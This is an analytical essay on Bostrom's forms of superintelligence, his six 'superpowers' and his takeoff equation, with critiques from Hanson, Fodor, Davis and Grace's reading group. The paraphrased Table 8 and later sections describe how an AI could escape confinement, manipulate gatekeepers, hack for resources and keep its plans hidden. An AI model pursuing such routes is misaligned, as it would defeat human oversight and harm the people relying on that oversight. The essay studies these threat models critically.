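# Bostrom's cognitive superpowers and forms of superintelligence: one quantity or several separate claims

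## Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence and six superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains. A machine could meet that definition, and so in principle could a biologically enhanced person or a very well organized group. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) examines how such an intellect might come about, what it could do and whether its makers could control it. In chapter 3 he divides superintelligence into three forms: speed, collective and quality. In chapter 6 he names six tasks, including hacking and strategizing, and says that a system that excels sufficiently at one of them has the corresponding "superpower."

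The three forms describe how a system outperforms people, while the six superpowers describe what it can get done in a world with other agents.

The general definition, on page 52, excludes systems that outperform people in only one narrow domain, such as chess programs and calculators. Bostrom concedes that the definition is otherwise loose, because systems with quite different strengths could meet it. He splits the idea into forms to make it more exact.

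Bostrom had earlier defined superintelligence differently. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) required an intellect that would far surpass the most gifted people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. It excluded companies and the scientific community. Bostrom wrote that they can do things no individual can, but "they are not intellects," and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The later *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* kept wisdom and social skills in the definition. By 2014 Bostrom had dropped wisdom and included organizations. Once a firm or a research field can count as an intelligence, the ability to coordinate many people becomes part of what the word means.

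### Speed, collective and quality

A speed superintelligence is a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's simplest example, on page 53, is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain detailed enough to think as the brain does. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

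To a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, the physical world would seem so slow that a dropped teacup would take hours to reach the carpet. At a million times human speed, a signal to the other side of the globe would seem to take as long as a long-haul flight does now. Bostrom therefore expects a fast mind to prefer digital work. In an endnote, he doubts whether a human-like mind could go on for thousands of subjective years without psychological trouble. In another, he allows that a very fast system that could do everything except dance a mazurka would still qualify, since his interest lies in abilities "that have economic or strategic significance." Even the plainest of the three definitions therefore depends on which abilities have important consequences.

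On page 54, Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance across many very general domains vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. His examples of collective intelligence at today's level are firms, work teams, academic fields and countries. Such a system improves when it gains members, or when its members become more capable or better organized. Neither a new conference format that helped scholars exchange information nor a 50% increase in the world's population would be enough to produce a collective superintelligence.

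In a comment on *Superintelligence 5* (2014), the researcher Katja Grace's post about chapter 3 for her online reading group on the book, one participant pointed out that Bostrom seems to set that bar differently for collectives and individuals. A single mind has to outperform the best human minds, while a collective has to outperform the best existing collectives, which are already better than any one person at a great many things. The participant doubted that a threshold that varies with the kind of entity is much use in an argument. The objection is fair, because two systems can both count as superintelligent while differing enormously in what they can do.

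A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter. Bostrom admits on page 56 that this notion is murky, since nobody has encountered a mind above the human range, so he explains it by comparing humans with other animals. Chimpanzees have no complex structured language, use tools in a rudimentary way at best, and have little ability to make long-term plans. Intensive training by humans does not close the gap. Speed and the number of minds do not fully explain it either, since elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do. The gap between a quality superintelligence and humans would be at least as large as the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

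His second example comes from neurology. People with congenital amusia cannot recognize a simple tune but perform normally in most other respects. Bostrom infers that human talents depend on specialized neural circuitry as well as enough general intelligence, and that there may be useful talents no human has. This is hard to reconcile with the view that intelligence is a single quantity.

Grace compared a better mind to a better baker, who might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better ones. She found the collective form the odd one out of the three, because combining many intellects seems to be a means of becoming faster or better, and she doubted that it is a separate way of being better. Bostrom notes that the three forms have different strengths. On page 58 he suggests that, other things being equal, a speed superintelligence excels at tasks that require a long series of sequential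 steps. A collective excels at tasks that people can split into parts, work on in parallel and check one solution at a time, such as building a space shuttle or running a chain of hamburger restaurants. It also does well at tasks that need many perspectives and skills at once.

Quality would matter most for problems whose parts depend on one another so closely that nobody can solve or check them separately. Bostrom notes that one genius wrote *In Search of Lost Time*, and doubts that an office building full of hacks could have produced its equal. He suspects that some strategic thinking and some scientific breakthroughs are of this sort, though he says that no one can yet list such problems.

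### Direct and indirect reach

To compare the forms, Bostrom distinguishes direct from indirect reach. A system's direct reach consists of the problems it can solve with its current abilities, while its indirect reach includes those it could solve after building the abilities or tools it lacks. In an example from the endnotes to chapter 6, colonizing other galaxies is far outside humanity's direct reach but could be within its indirect reach if humanity were patient and unified.

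The three forms may have no definite order in direct reach, since much depends on how fast the speed superintelligence is and how superior the quality superintelligence is. Bostrom argues that their indirect reach is equal, because a superintelligence of any form could over time develop the technology to create the other two. By the same reasoning, present-day human intelligence has the same indirect reach, provided that people will eventually build some form of superintelligence. The three forms differ from humanity in that each could create the others sooner than people could create any of them.

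Equality of this kind is a weak claim, for a reason Bostrom gives in an endnote about a related case. An average person with unlimited paper and time could carry out by hand any computation that a computer can perform, so the two are formally equal, but this tells us very little in practice. Bostrom remarks that a typical person with an IQ of 85 could learn to follow the steps, yet presumably could not develop general relativity, and he turns to what systems can achieve with finite memory and in reasonable time. The same caution applies to indirect reach, because "over time" sets no limit on the time, and other agents continue to act in the meantime. Bostrom acknowledges that competition matters on page 99, where he says that the absolute level of a superintelligence's capability matters little, once past some minimum, when there are no competing agents.

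### A list of tasks in place of a score

Bostrom opens Chapter 6 by asking whether a digital superintelligent agent could take control of the world if it wanted to. Answering that requires some description of what the agent can do, and Bostrom would have liked a number. He considers two familiar measures on page 93. Elo ratings measure the relative strength of players in games such as chess, but whether a superintelligence wins at chess would not affect anyone's fate. IQ scores are informative only because researchers know how they correlate, in humans, with results that people care about, such as success at school and in demanding jobs.

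Bostrom then asks the reader to suppose that a future AI is known to have an IQ of 6,455. We could not infer from this what the AI could actually do. We could not even infer that it had the general intelligence of an ordinary adult, since it might be a bundle of special-purpose programs that solve typical test questions superbly and do little else. The AI researcher Shane Legg proposed a more abstract measure, which scores an agent by its expected performance across a vast range of possible environments, weighted by how simple each one is to describe. Bostrom thinks work of this kind may prove useful for science, but it would still leave open what a given superhuman score means for practical results.

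So he lists strategically important tasks instead, and asks whether any hypothetical system has the skills to succeed at them. His Table 8 (page 94) is paraphrased below.

| Task | Skills | Strategic use |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Programming AI, research on cognitive enhancement, improving the ways in which groups form beliefs | The system raises its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities, analysis aimed at a distant goal | Reaching distant goals, overcoming intelligent opposition |
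| Social manipulation | Modeling people and societies, manipulation, persuasive rhetoric | Recruiting human supporters, talking gatekeepers into releasing a confined AI, swaying states and organizations |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws in computer systems | Seizing computing power, escaping confinement, stealing money, hijacking infrastructure or military robots |
| Technology research | Designing and modeling advanced technologies, such as biotechnology and nanotechnology, and the paths to them | Military force, surveillance, automated space colonization |
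| Economic productivity | The various skills behind paid intellectual work | Wealth that buys influence, services and hardware |

Intelligence amplification differs from the other five superpowers because it produces more ability. More depends on it than on any of the others, since it is the main route Bostrom describes from one ability to all the rest. Its skills extend beyond programming to improving how a society arrives at its beliefs, so, like the collective form in chapter 3, it brings social organization into the idea of intelligence.

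Some of the six superpowers are more specific than others. Hacking is an established trade with recognizable experts. Economic productivity covers nearly all paid intellectual work, and Bostrom says in an endnote that an AI would need competence in many domains to raise world output directly and substantially. In technology research, a superintelligence would excel at designing and modeling new structures, but where design cannot replace physical experiment, its advantage would depend on its access to laboratories.

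Several of the uses overlap. A confined AI could escape by persuading its keepers or by exploiting a flaw in the software that holds it. It could get money or computing power through theft or work. One ability can therefore substitute for another in a particular job, but this doesn't imply that a system good at the first is also good at the second.

Grace asked readers of *Superintelligence 8* (2014), a post on the chapter, which strategically important skills the table leaves out. One participant proposed research in fundamental physics, though its value would depend on what present theories are missing. The same participant could not imagine a strategizing superpower that did not turn into superb skill in more specific fields. This doubt matters because strategizing is the hardest of the six superpowers to observe by itself. The evidence of a good plan is a result such as a won contest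 or a profitable firm, which also depends on other abilities.

### What makes an ability a superpower

Table 8 alone does not specify how good a system must be. Bostrom addresses this near the end of the chapter, on page 104, where he explains that "superpower" is a relative term. A system excels at strategizing, social manipulation or hacking if it is highly skilled compared with other agents, such as strategic rivals, the people it wants to influence, or computer security experts. The condition is stricter for intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity. An agent has one of these superpowers only if its capabilities "substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of the global civilization."

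Grace's summary applies the stricter condition, outperforming everyone else combined, to all six superpowers. Bostrom's wording encourages that reading because he presents the second group as relative in the same sense as the first, but he makes the comparison with everyone else combined only for the second group. The difference is considerable, since a hacker who is better than any single security expert in the world may still lose to all of them working together.

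Bostrom concludes from his definition that at most one agent can hold a given superpower at any time. Where the stricter condition applies, this follows because two agents cannot each exceed a total that includes the other. For strategizing, social manipulation and hacking, it follows only if "other agents" includes every rival, however strong. In an endnote, Bostrom allows that it can be useful to speak of two AIs as both having a superpower, each relative to a field of action that excludes the other.

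A system can therefore gain or lose a superpower without changing, because its rivals fell behind or caught up. By the same standard, Bostrom observes, an AI with a narrow specialty that earned its owners several billion dollars a year would still fall four orders of magnitude short of the rest of the world economy. Evidence that a machine beats individual experts, or even good teams of them, cannot establish a superpower, because the comparison is with civilization as a whole.

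### Where Bostrom himself pulls the abilities apart

Bostrom writes that a full-blown superintelligence would have all six superpowers (p. 93). He says it is unclear whether a more limited system could have some of them but lack the rest for a significant time. Building a machine with even one of them seems "AI-complete" to him, meaning as hard as creating human-level AI in general. If so, whoever built a machine with one superpower would probably have the means to develop the others.

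He nevertheless describes two conceivable exceptions. A collective superintelligence of many human-like minds might have the economic productivity superpower but lack the strategizing one. Its members could all do excellent work even if the collective had no talent for pursuing a long-term goal. A specialized engineering AI might have only the technology research superpower. It might simulate molecules and design tiny machines from a user's rough description, and even supply a blueprint for getting from existing biotechnology to the factories needed to build them. Bostrom finds this second case more plausible if mastering a single technological field is enough to produce an overwhelmingly superior general-purpose technology.

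Bostrom then partly retracts this. To be of much use, the engineering AI might have to work out what its users want, predict how a design will behave outside the simulation, cope with unforeseen faults and procure materials. These tasks require a wide range of faculties. Bostrom gives no probability for either exception and no evidence from actual systems for or against them.

Bostrom is firmer about wisdom, which he describes as the ability to get the important things approximately right (p. 55) and does not count as part of intelligence. An organization of superbly coordinated knowledge workers could run most kinds of businesses and invent most kinds of technologies, yet neglect a danger to its own existence, grow explosively for a short while and collapse. It would still be a collective superintelligence if it solved intellectual problems well enough across enough domains. Bostrom warns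 against rolling every desirable trait into "one giant amorphous concept of mental functioning," as though one admirable quality never came without the others. He has moral qualities and good judgment in mind, but the warning applies equally to traits that are merely useful, since a system might be good at persuasion without being good at planning or breaking into computers.

On page 95, however, Bostrom makes a claim that counts against these separations. He says that a system with the intelligence amplification superpower could use it to acquire any of the others it lacked at the outset. The strategizing superpower might also work, if the system managed to become the project that human AI researchers focus on. Participants in Grace's reading group suggested other routes, including persuading researchers to help, and raising money by hacking and spending it on the same research.

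Bostrom's list of six superpowers is a set of definitions, so no experiment could refute it. But experiments could test whether the abilities arrive together, and whether a system with one of them can use it to get the rest. Either claim could be true of some abilities and false of others, so each of the six needs its own evidence.

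## Where the forms and superpowers become one quantity

In chapter 6 Bostrom lists tasks instead of giving a superintelligence a score. But in chapter 4 he draws intelligence as the height of a line on a graph. That chapter is about how long a machine would take to get from roughly human ability to superintelligence, a transition he calls the takeoff, and its Figure 7 (p. 63) plots "system capability" against time.

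Two horizontal lines cross the graph. The human baseline marks the effective intellectual capabilities of a representative adult with the information sources and technological aids of a developed country. The civilization baseline marks the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. Bostrom fixes both at their 2014 level. The takeoff begins when a machine reaches the human baseline and ends when it is vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. A fast takeoff would last minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely, though he does not rule out a slow one (p. 77).

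Both baselines measure more than thinking. An adult with a library and a computer can solve problems they could not solve without them. Humanity's combined capability depends on schools, firms, scientific journals and everything else that lets people divide work and keep the results. Bostrom puts both baselines on one axis, which treats the difference between a person and a civilization as one of amount. But a machine might surpass all of humanity at finding proofs and still do worse than an ordinary adult at running a shop. The graph has no place for such a machine, because it would lie above the upper line for one task and below the lower line for the other.

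Bostrom borrows a second scale with a single dimension from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (p. 70). It runs from a mouse through a chimpanzee to a "village idiot" and Einstein, with the last two very close together. Yudkowsky wants to correct people's habit of seeing a vast gap between the dull and the brilliant. He may be right about the habit, but his scale merges into one quantity several faculties, including language, tool use and planning, that Bostrom had used in chapter 3 to explain the gap between chimpanzees and people.

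### The growth equation

On page 65 Bostrom writes the speed of the takeoff as a fraction:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. It can rise and fall, as in a jigsaw puzzle, where the corners and edges are easy, the middle is harder and the last pieces are easy again. Bostrom says the expression is "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to quantify its terms.

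Bostrom counts better algorithms, more knowledge and more hardware as increases in the same quantity, intelligence, although they are very different changes. On page 71 he imagines a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at computer speed. Within a few weeks it has mastered the Library of Congress, and he then calls it at least weakly superintelligent. Most of what the machine gained is the work of earlier generations, so accumulated culture has become part of its intelligence.

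In Box 4 (pp. 75–77), Bostrom turns the fraction into a differential equation, dI/dt = O/R, where I is the system's intelligence, O is the optimization power and R is the recalcitrance. The optimization power is the sum of the efforts of the system, the project that runs it, and the rest of the world. At first, people supply nearly all of it. The system's contribution overtakes theirs at a point Bostrom calls the crossover, and from then on each improvement adds substantially to the effort behind the next one.

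To work out examples, Bostrom assumes that the AI applies all its intelligence to increasing its own intelligence, and he sets its contribution to that work equal to I. This reduces the list of abilities to one number, which stands for both general capability, as on the vertical axis of Figure 7, and skill at designing AI. If a system improved only at persuasion or hacking, its I would rise, and by the equation it would contribute that much more to AI design.

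In Bostrom's first example, recalcitrance is a constant, k, and the AI supplies all the effort. Then dI/dt = I/k, so intelligence grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time.

In the second example, people supply a roughly constant effort, c, before the crossover, and the system's capability doubles every 18 months. Bostrom takes this rate from software advances and Moore's law, the observation that computing power per dollar doubles at about that rate. Constant effort can produce steady doubling only if the system gets easier to improve as it improves, so he sets recalcitrance at 1/I. The equation becomes dI/dt = cI. With a doubling time of 18 months, c is ln 2/18, or about 0.0385 per month.

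Then the system begins to contribute, and total effort becomes c + I:

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

If t is measured from the crossover, where I = c, integrating the equation gives ct = ln(2I/(c + I)). The system has doubled, to I = 2c, when ct = ln(4/3), which is after about 7.5 months. As I grows without limit, the fraction approaches 2 and t approaches (ln 2)/c, so growth becomes infinite at 18 months, exactly one of the old doubling times.

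Shortly before that date, the system's general capability has grown a thousandfold, and Bostrom says it has become a speed superintelligence. But the equation has no term for speed, so the same growth could equally mean a thousand times as many copies or some improvement in the quality of thought.

Bostrom presents both examples as illustrations. He expects growth to slow near the physical limits of computing, and he claims only that feedback after the crossover tends strongly to make the takeoff faster than it would otherwise be. In his second example, he infers falling recalcitrance from the historical rate only on the condition that people achieved that rate with roughly constant effort. If effort had doubled along with capability, recalcitrance would have been constant, and a system that kept that recalcitrance after the crossover would grow exponentially, with no date at which growth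 becomes infinite.

### When only part of the capability improves AI

Bostrom's second example assumes that the system's contribution equals I. Suppose instead that only a fraction, f, of measured capability serves self-improvement, because the rest consists of skills such as persuasion that do not help anyone design AI. Effort is then c + fI. The following calculation is not Bostrom's, but it keeps everything else in his example, including the start at I = c.

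The equation dI/dt = (c + fI) × I has the same kind of solution, and growth becomes infinite after 18 × ln((1 + f)/f)/ln 2 months. The table gives this time for several values of f, along with the month in which the system's own effort equals the human effort.

| Fraction f of capability that serves self-improvement | System's effort equals human effort (months) | Growth becomes infinite (months) |
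|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bostrom's case) | 0 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 44 | 62 |
| 0.01 | 102 | 120 |
| 0 | never | never |

Reducing f from 1 to 0.1 adds 44 months, and each further tenfold reduction adds close to five years. During the wait, people do most of the work, and capability at first keeps growing at close to its old pace.

The last two columns always differ by 18 months. Bostrom defines the crossover by effort, so he could reply that a smaller f only postpones the crossover without changing his account of what happens afterwards. That is correct as long as f stays constant, but it makes a measurement of general capability much less useful for predicting when the explosion will come. With f at 0.01, the machine must become a hundred times as capable as it was at the start before it contributes as much to its own improvement as people do.

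A constant fraction is a generous assumption. If a system's other skills improved while its skill at AI design stood still, its contribution would stay fixed. If that contribution equaled the human one, capability would double every nine months instead of every 18, but it would never become infinite in finite time. The explosion therefore requires skill at AI design to keep rising along with the other skills that "intelligence" covers. Finding out how much AI systems now help to improve AI requires evidence from outside the equation.

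### Conversion

Bostrom has reason to expect the abilities to rise together even if they are distinct, because a system can use one to obtain another. He makes two versions of this claim. One is that the three forms of superintelligence have equal indirect reach, and the other is that intelligence amplification or strategizing can yield the remaining superpowers.

On page 92 Bostrom uses conversion to answer a common picture of AI as a clever nerd, good at mathematics and programming but hopeless with people. He grants that an early self-improving AI, or "seed AI", might resemble this. But a system with enough skill at improving AI could build whatever abilities it lacked, including empathy and political acumen. On page 99 he adds that a system with no competitors could also gain the full set of superpowers by combining strategizing with social manipulation.

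Economic productivity can be turned into intelligence without any research, because money buys computing power and computing power increases intelligence. Bostrom estimates on page 72 that in the short term twice the funding buys twice as many computers. A program that runs on a personal computer could expand by a factor of thousands for only a million dollars, but he adds that one that already needs a supercomputer would cost far more to scale. He also says that in a competitive market the price of running one more copy of a digital worker should rise until it roughly equals what that copy earns. The same money can therefore buy less intelligence as more buyers arrive.

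A commenter on the forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suspects that the nearest thing to a general intelligence module is a module for acquiring skills, which is not generally intelligent by itself but produces specialized modules for particular domains. People can learn very different skills with practice, but the commenter thinks they are probably limited by whether a new domain maps easily onto one of the ways of thinking they were born with. If machines work similarly, they could convert ability readily into some skills but poorly into others.

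Conversion also needs materials. A system learning persuasion needs people to practice on, or good records of how people respond, and a faster mind does not make its listeners answer faster. Bostrom's premise is plausible if it means that a very capable system could eventually obtain the other abilities. The growth equation requires a stronger premise, because the abilities remain separate quantities until conversion is complete.

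### Cheap coordination

The second premise that joins the abilities concerns groups. A larger group of people is often less than the sum of its members. Bostrom says the recalcitrance of organizations is high, because vast effort goes into improving them but humanity's total capacity improves by perhaps a couple of percent a year (p. 67). If groups of machines had the same trouble, adding computers would increase the group's ability much less than proportionally.

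Bostrom expects digital minds to avoid much of this trouble. On pages 60–61 he introduces the "copy clan," a group of identical or almost identical programs that share a goal. Its members would have no conflicting interests to reconcile, and they could share what they learn. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of an AI that periodically synchronize their databases, so that every copy knows whatever any copy learned in the previous hour. He notes that this requires a standard format for representing knowledge, and that the first brain emulations in particular could not swap memories this way.

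In chapter 5, Bostrom extends the argument from copies to the parts of a single AI. A growing firm has to deal with bureaucracy, employees who pursue their own interests, and leaks. An AI's modules need not have preferences that differ from those of the whole, so an AI could avoid many of these problems and keep its long-range plans secret, with no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe (p. 79).

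Bostrom gives a political example on page 89. Sixty of a hundred conspirators could seize power and exclude the other forty, but then thirty-five of the sixty could exclude the remaining twenty-five, and so on. Each conspirator thus has a reason to uphold the existing rules. A single unified AI would not face this problem.

These claims support Bostrom's view (p. 72) that once the software is intelligent, collective intelligence grows with the number of copies, and so with the number of computers available to run them. Faster computers similarly increase speed intelligence. He says the case for quality intelligence is less straightforward, but in chapter 3 he allows that a collective could become so well integrated that it becomes a single mind, and so a quality superintelligence (p. 56). With coordination, more hardware can therefore produce a collective superintelligence, which can in time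 become a quality superintelligence.

The copy clan deals with conflicting goals more convincingly than with other causes of failure. People with the same goal still have to decide who does what, combine partial results and notice when a colleague has gone wrong. Shared memory helps with the first two tasks but may do little for the third, since identical programs could make the same mistake and so fail to notice it in one another's work. Programs can also share an ancestor without sharing a goal, because copies given an instruction such as "protect yourself" would each protect something different. Experiments with groups of AI agents can measure how much these difficulties reduce performance. Bostrom presents the advantages as properties of software in general and has no such experiments to cite.

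### Hanson on "betterness"

The economist Robin Hanson questioned the single quantity three years before Bostrom's book came out. In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), he imagines someone who discovers a good general theory of "betterness," becomes ever better, and might soon own, rule or conquer the world. It would then seem very important that the discoverer be nice. Hanson admits this sounds silly. He sees little reason to expect a useful grand theory of betterness beyond what people already know, because "betterness" is mostly a concept about people and what they want. He thinks those who worry about an intelligence explosion tell nearly the same story about "intelligence."

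Hanson's analogy works against anyone who infers a common cause from a common name. We call a cup of tea, a car and a planet "better" for unrelated reasons, and no mechanism improves all of them. But the kinds of thinking might have more in common. Memory, learning and search through possible solutions plausibly contribute to many intellectual tasks, so a machine with more of each could improve at all those tasks without any theory of what makes things better. The analogy doesn't settle whether scores on different tests rise together, which is an empirical question.

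Self-improvement may not need a grand theory either. Bostrom observes on page 60 that software is easy to edit. Researchers could add neurons to one region of an emulated brain, see how it performs, and keep or discard the change. This trial and error can succeed without anyone understanding why, but each trial needs a test of whether the new version is better. The problem of the single quantity then returns in practice, because a change that helps on one test may harm something nobody measured.

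Hanson had also argued from a historical case. In the 2008 exchange collected as Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, he imagines a company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. The closest attempt he knows of was by the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could form a set of mutually improving tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing to a thousand computer professionals. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed.

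Hanson points out that the tools did not seem to make Engelbart's team radically more productive, "even at the task of improving their tools." He believes that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. In the altered growth equation, f was small even though Engelbart's computers were becoming much more capable.

Yudkowsky replied that the difference lies in how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its own improvement and how earlier gains help produce later ones. He thinks these factors explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson answered that he saw no more cumulative advantage in AI systems than in human teams with tools. The Engelbart case shows that a real group can have excellent tools and an explicit plan for recursive improvement and still not take off. It is weaker evidence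 about a system that can redesign itself, since Engelbart could improve his team's software but not their brains.

Hanson's doubts are specifically about a "local" intelligence explosion, which he describes in a passage from his book *The Age of Em*. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In this scenario, a single AI and its small team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, then find a big innovation in the AI's software architecture. One could accept Hanson's doubts and still expect AI to accelerate progress across the whole economy.

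A post on the economics site Econlib (2013) makes two further objections. Even very intelligent people who devote their lives to studying intelligence don't seem to get smarter, and self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off. The first objection has the same weakness as the Engelbart case, because nobody can edit a human brain as a programmer edits code. The second is right about the long run, and Bostrom accepts it when he mentions physical limits, but it leaves open whether growth would level off slightly above human ability or far beyond it.

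Yudkowsky has tried to make that question precise. In his abstract in *New report*, the post announcing his technical report, he identifies the key issue as the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how far extra computing power or better algorithms yield mental work that in turn produces larger, faster or better-designed brains. He was developing the statistician I. J. Good's argument that a machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still. In the report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he uses "agency" instead of "agent" to include well-coordinated groups, so coordination becomes part of what grows, as it does in Bostrom's collective form.

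### Fodor's dilemma

James Fodor directly criticizes Box 4 in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), the first of five essays he posted to an online forum for effective altruists. He believes that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses. Sometimes it means the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do. In the growth equation, it means a measurable quantity on a single dimension. In chapter 7, where Bostrom discusses an AI's goals, it means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends.

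Fodor argues that the case for an intelligence explosion depends on switching between the first two senses of intelligence. In the broad sense, the whole range of human abilities, a superintelligence must be good at building AI because people can build AI. But exponential growth requires the narrow sense, a single number, because only a single variable can grow at a rate proportional to itself. A bundle of distinct abilities has no such variable, while a machine that scores highly on a single number might still be useless at designing AI. Fodor judges a quick takeoff likely only if intelligence is one number, and the possession of all six superpowers likely only if it is the whole range of human abilities.

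A commenter on the essay called the single quantity a red herring, since an AI could make recursive progress on several variables at once. The mathematics supports this, because a system with a separate equation for each ability can still grow explosively when the effort behind each ability depends on all the others. Fodor is therefore wrong if he means that only a single variable permits runaway growth.

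But using several equations means estimating, for each pair of abilities, how much the first contributes to the second and how hard the second is to improve. Fodor mentions that the abilities behind AI design may each need to be improved in the right balance. If so, the slowest to improve could limit overall progress. A machine that writes code a thousand times faster gains little if it still has to wait for the same experiments to finish. Bostrom's equation leaves out such bottlenecks because it uses a single quantity, which can't show one ability lagging behind another.

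The second half of the dilemma weakens Bostrom's argument less. In chapter 6 he describes a seed AI as a system that is already good at improving AI, a skill he thinks is closely related to mathematics and programming (p. 92). He does not infer this skill from a high general score. Such a system can start without the other superpowers and obtain them later. This avoids the switch between meanings that Fodor describes, but the argument then depends on a narrow system turning one superb skill into all the others before rivals or its makers interfere.

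### Separating intellect from resources

A general definition might restore the single quantity on firmer ground. Shane Legg, whose measure Bostrom considers and sets aside in chapter 6, developed it with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols, the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

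where the sum runs over all the environments μ in a very large class. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest computer program that describes that environment, so that simple environments count for more. The result is one number for any agent, human or machine.

However, if intelligence is success at goals, anything that helps an agent succeed could count as intelligence. An investor with a billion dollars can achieve more than an equally shrewd investor with a thousand. Legg and Hutter's formula avoids the crudest version of this mistake because every agent faces the same environments, so none starts out richer. But the formula ignores how much computation an agent needs. Two agents that choose the same actions get the same score, even if one runs on a laptop and the other needs a building full of processors.

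Yudkowsky proposed defining intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. He uses "optimization power" to mean an agent's success in steering the world towards outcomes it prefers, whereas Bostrom uses it in his growth equation to mean the effort that goes into improving a system. If two agents steer equally well and one uses half the resources, that one is twice as intelligent by Yudkowsky's definition.

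This ratio separates a clever agent from one that just has more resources, but someone still has to decide what counts as a resource. Time, energy, computing power, money and human helpers have no common unit, and an agent that uses little of one may use a lot of another. Knowledge is even harder to classify. If the machine that read the Library of Congress does better afterwards, the books could count as a resource it consumed, or the learning could count as part of its mind. The same choice arises for tools that a system has built for itself. The ratio also has to be averaged over different kinds of task, and the weights can change which of two agents scores higher.

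The two accounts give different results for copying. If ten copies of a program on ten computers achieve ten times as much as one, Bostrom's reasoning on page 72 implies that collective intelligence has risen. Yudkowsky's ratio stays the same because achievement and resources both grew tenfold, and it falls if the copies get in one another's way. The total matters more than the ratio for the growth equation, because ten copies can put more design effort into the next system than one can, even if each works less efficiently.

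## Human dominance, and a planet with a million times more people

Bostrom uses two examples to show what more intelligence could achieve: humanity's rise to dominance over other animals, and MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with a million times Earth's population. He credits human dominance to better brains and MegaEarth's success to greater numbers. But culture contributes to both, so it is hard to tell how much of either result comes from intelligence.

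### What made people dominant

Bostrom opens Chapter 6 by claiming that people dominate the Earth mainly because their brains have a "slightly expanded set of faculties" compared with other animals (p. 91). Greater intelligence lets people pass on culture more efficiently, so knowledge and technology build up over the generations, and people now have space flight, hydrogen bombs and genetic engineering. He infers that anything much more intelligent than people could be extremely powerful. It could accumulate knowledge faster than we do, invent technologies sooner and make better strategies.

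Hardly anyone disputes that accumulated knowledge made people powerful, since nobody could build a hydrogen bomb starting from nothing. Katja Grace, in the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, questions whether general intelligence allowed that knowledge to accumulate, since the cause might have been improvements specific to storing and communicating information. If transmitting culture made people powerful, she argues, the natural conclusion is that better transmission would bring more power, through better languages, more bandwidth, and better storage and retrieval of facts. An AI may well have these advantages, but Grace notes that the discussion has mostly treated individual mental skills as the important innovation.

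If she is right, human history provides little evidence about what a single brilliant reasoner could do, and more about what ordinary minds can do when they have a good way to keep and share what they learn.

A participant in the same discussion thought that Bostrom assumes what he needs to prove when he credits human dominance to a slight improvement in general faculties, and listed three rival explanations. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon emphasizes the ability to process symbols. The linguist Noam Chomsky emphasizes recursion, the ability to place one structure inside another, such as a clause inside a sentence. The psychologist Michael Tomasello emphasizes the ability to share goals and intentions. Each ability is narrower than general intelligence, but symbols and recursion would also help a person thinking alone. One change in the brain could therefore have improved both reasoning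 and transmission.

In 2014, another participant doubted that better transmission would help machines much, because bandwidth and storage improve with hardware anyway and AI needed better algorithms instead. Large language models have since acquired much of their ability from text that people wrote.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes Bostrom's premise on different grounds. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), his review of the book, Davis points out that a much larger increase in brain size and complexity came before humans appeared and brought no comparable power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to stand to people as people stand to mice. Davis asks what would follow if the relation were more like that of an elephant to a mouse, since elephants have far larger brains than mice but do not rule over them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)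 replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that several claims Davis attributes to Bostrom, such as the "virtual omnipotence" of a superintelligence, are stronger than what Bostrom wrote. That correction is fair, but Davis's point about earlier brain growth does not depend on those claims.

Bostrom could answer Davis by appealing to a threshold. Suppose culture builds up only when each generation copies the last accurately enough to lose less than it adds. Brains could then grow for millions of years without bringing great power, until a small further improvement crossed the threshold and culture began to build up. But this would also make human history a poor guide to the next increase in intelligence, because people have already crossed that threshold. A more intelligent machine would have to cross another threshold or gain its power in some other way.

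A commenter in Grace's group also argued for a threshold, saying that people 20,000 years ago were closer in capability to chimpanzees than to people today with their technology. Another replied that Paleolithic humans spread over the whole planet, while chimpanzees did not. That spread shows that people had a large advantage before writing or cities, but they already had language, fire and clothing, which they had learned from one another.

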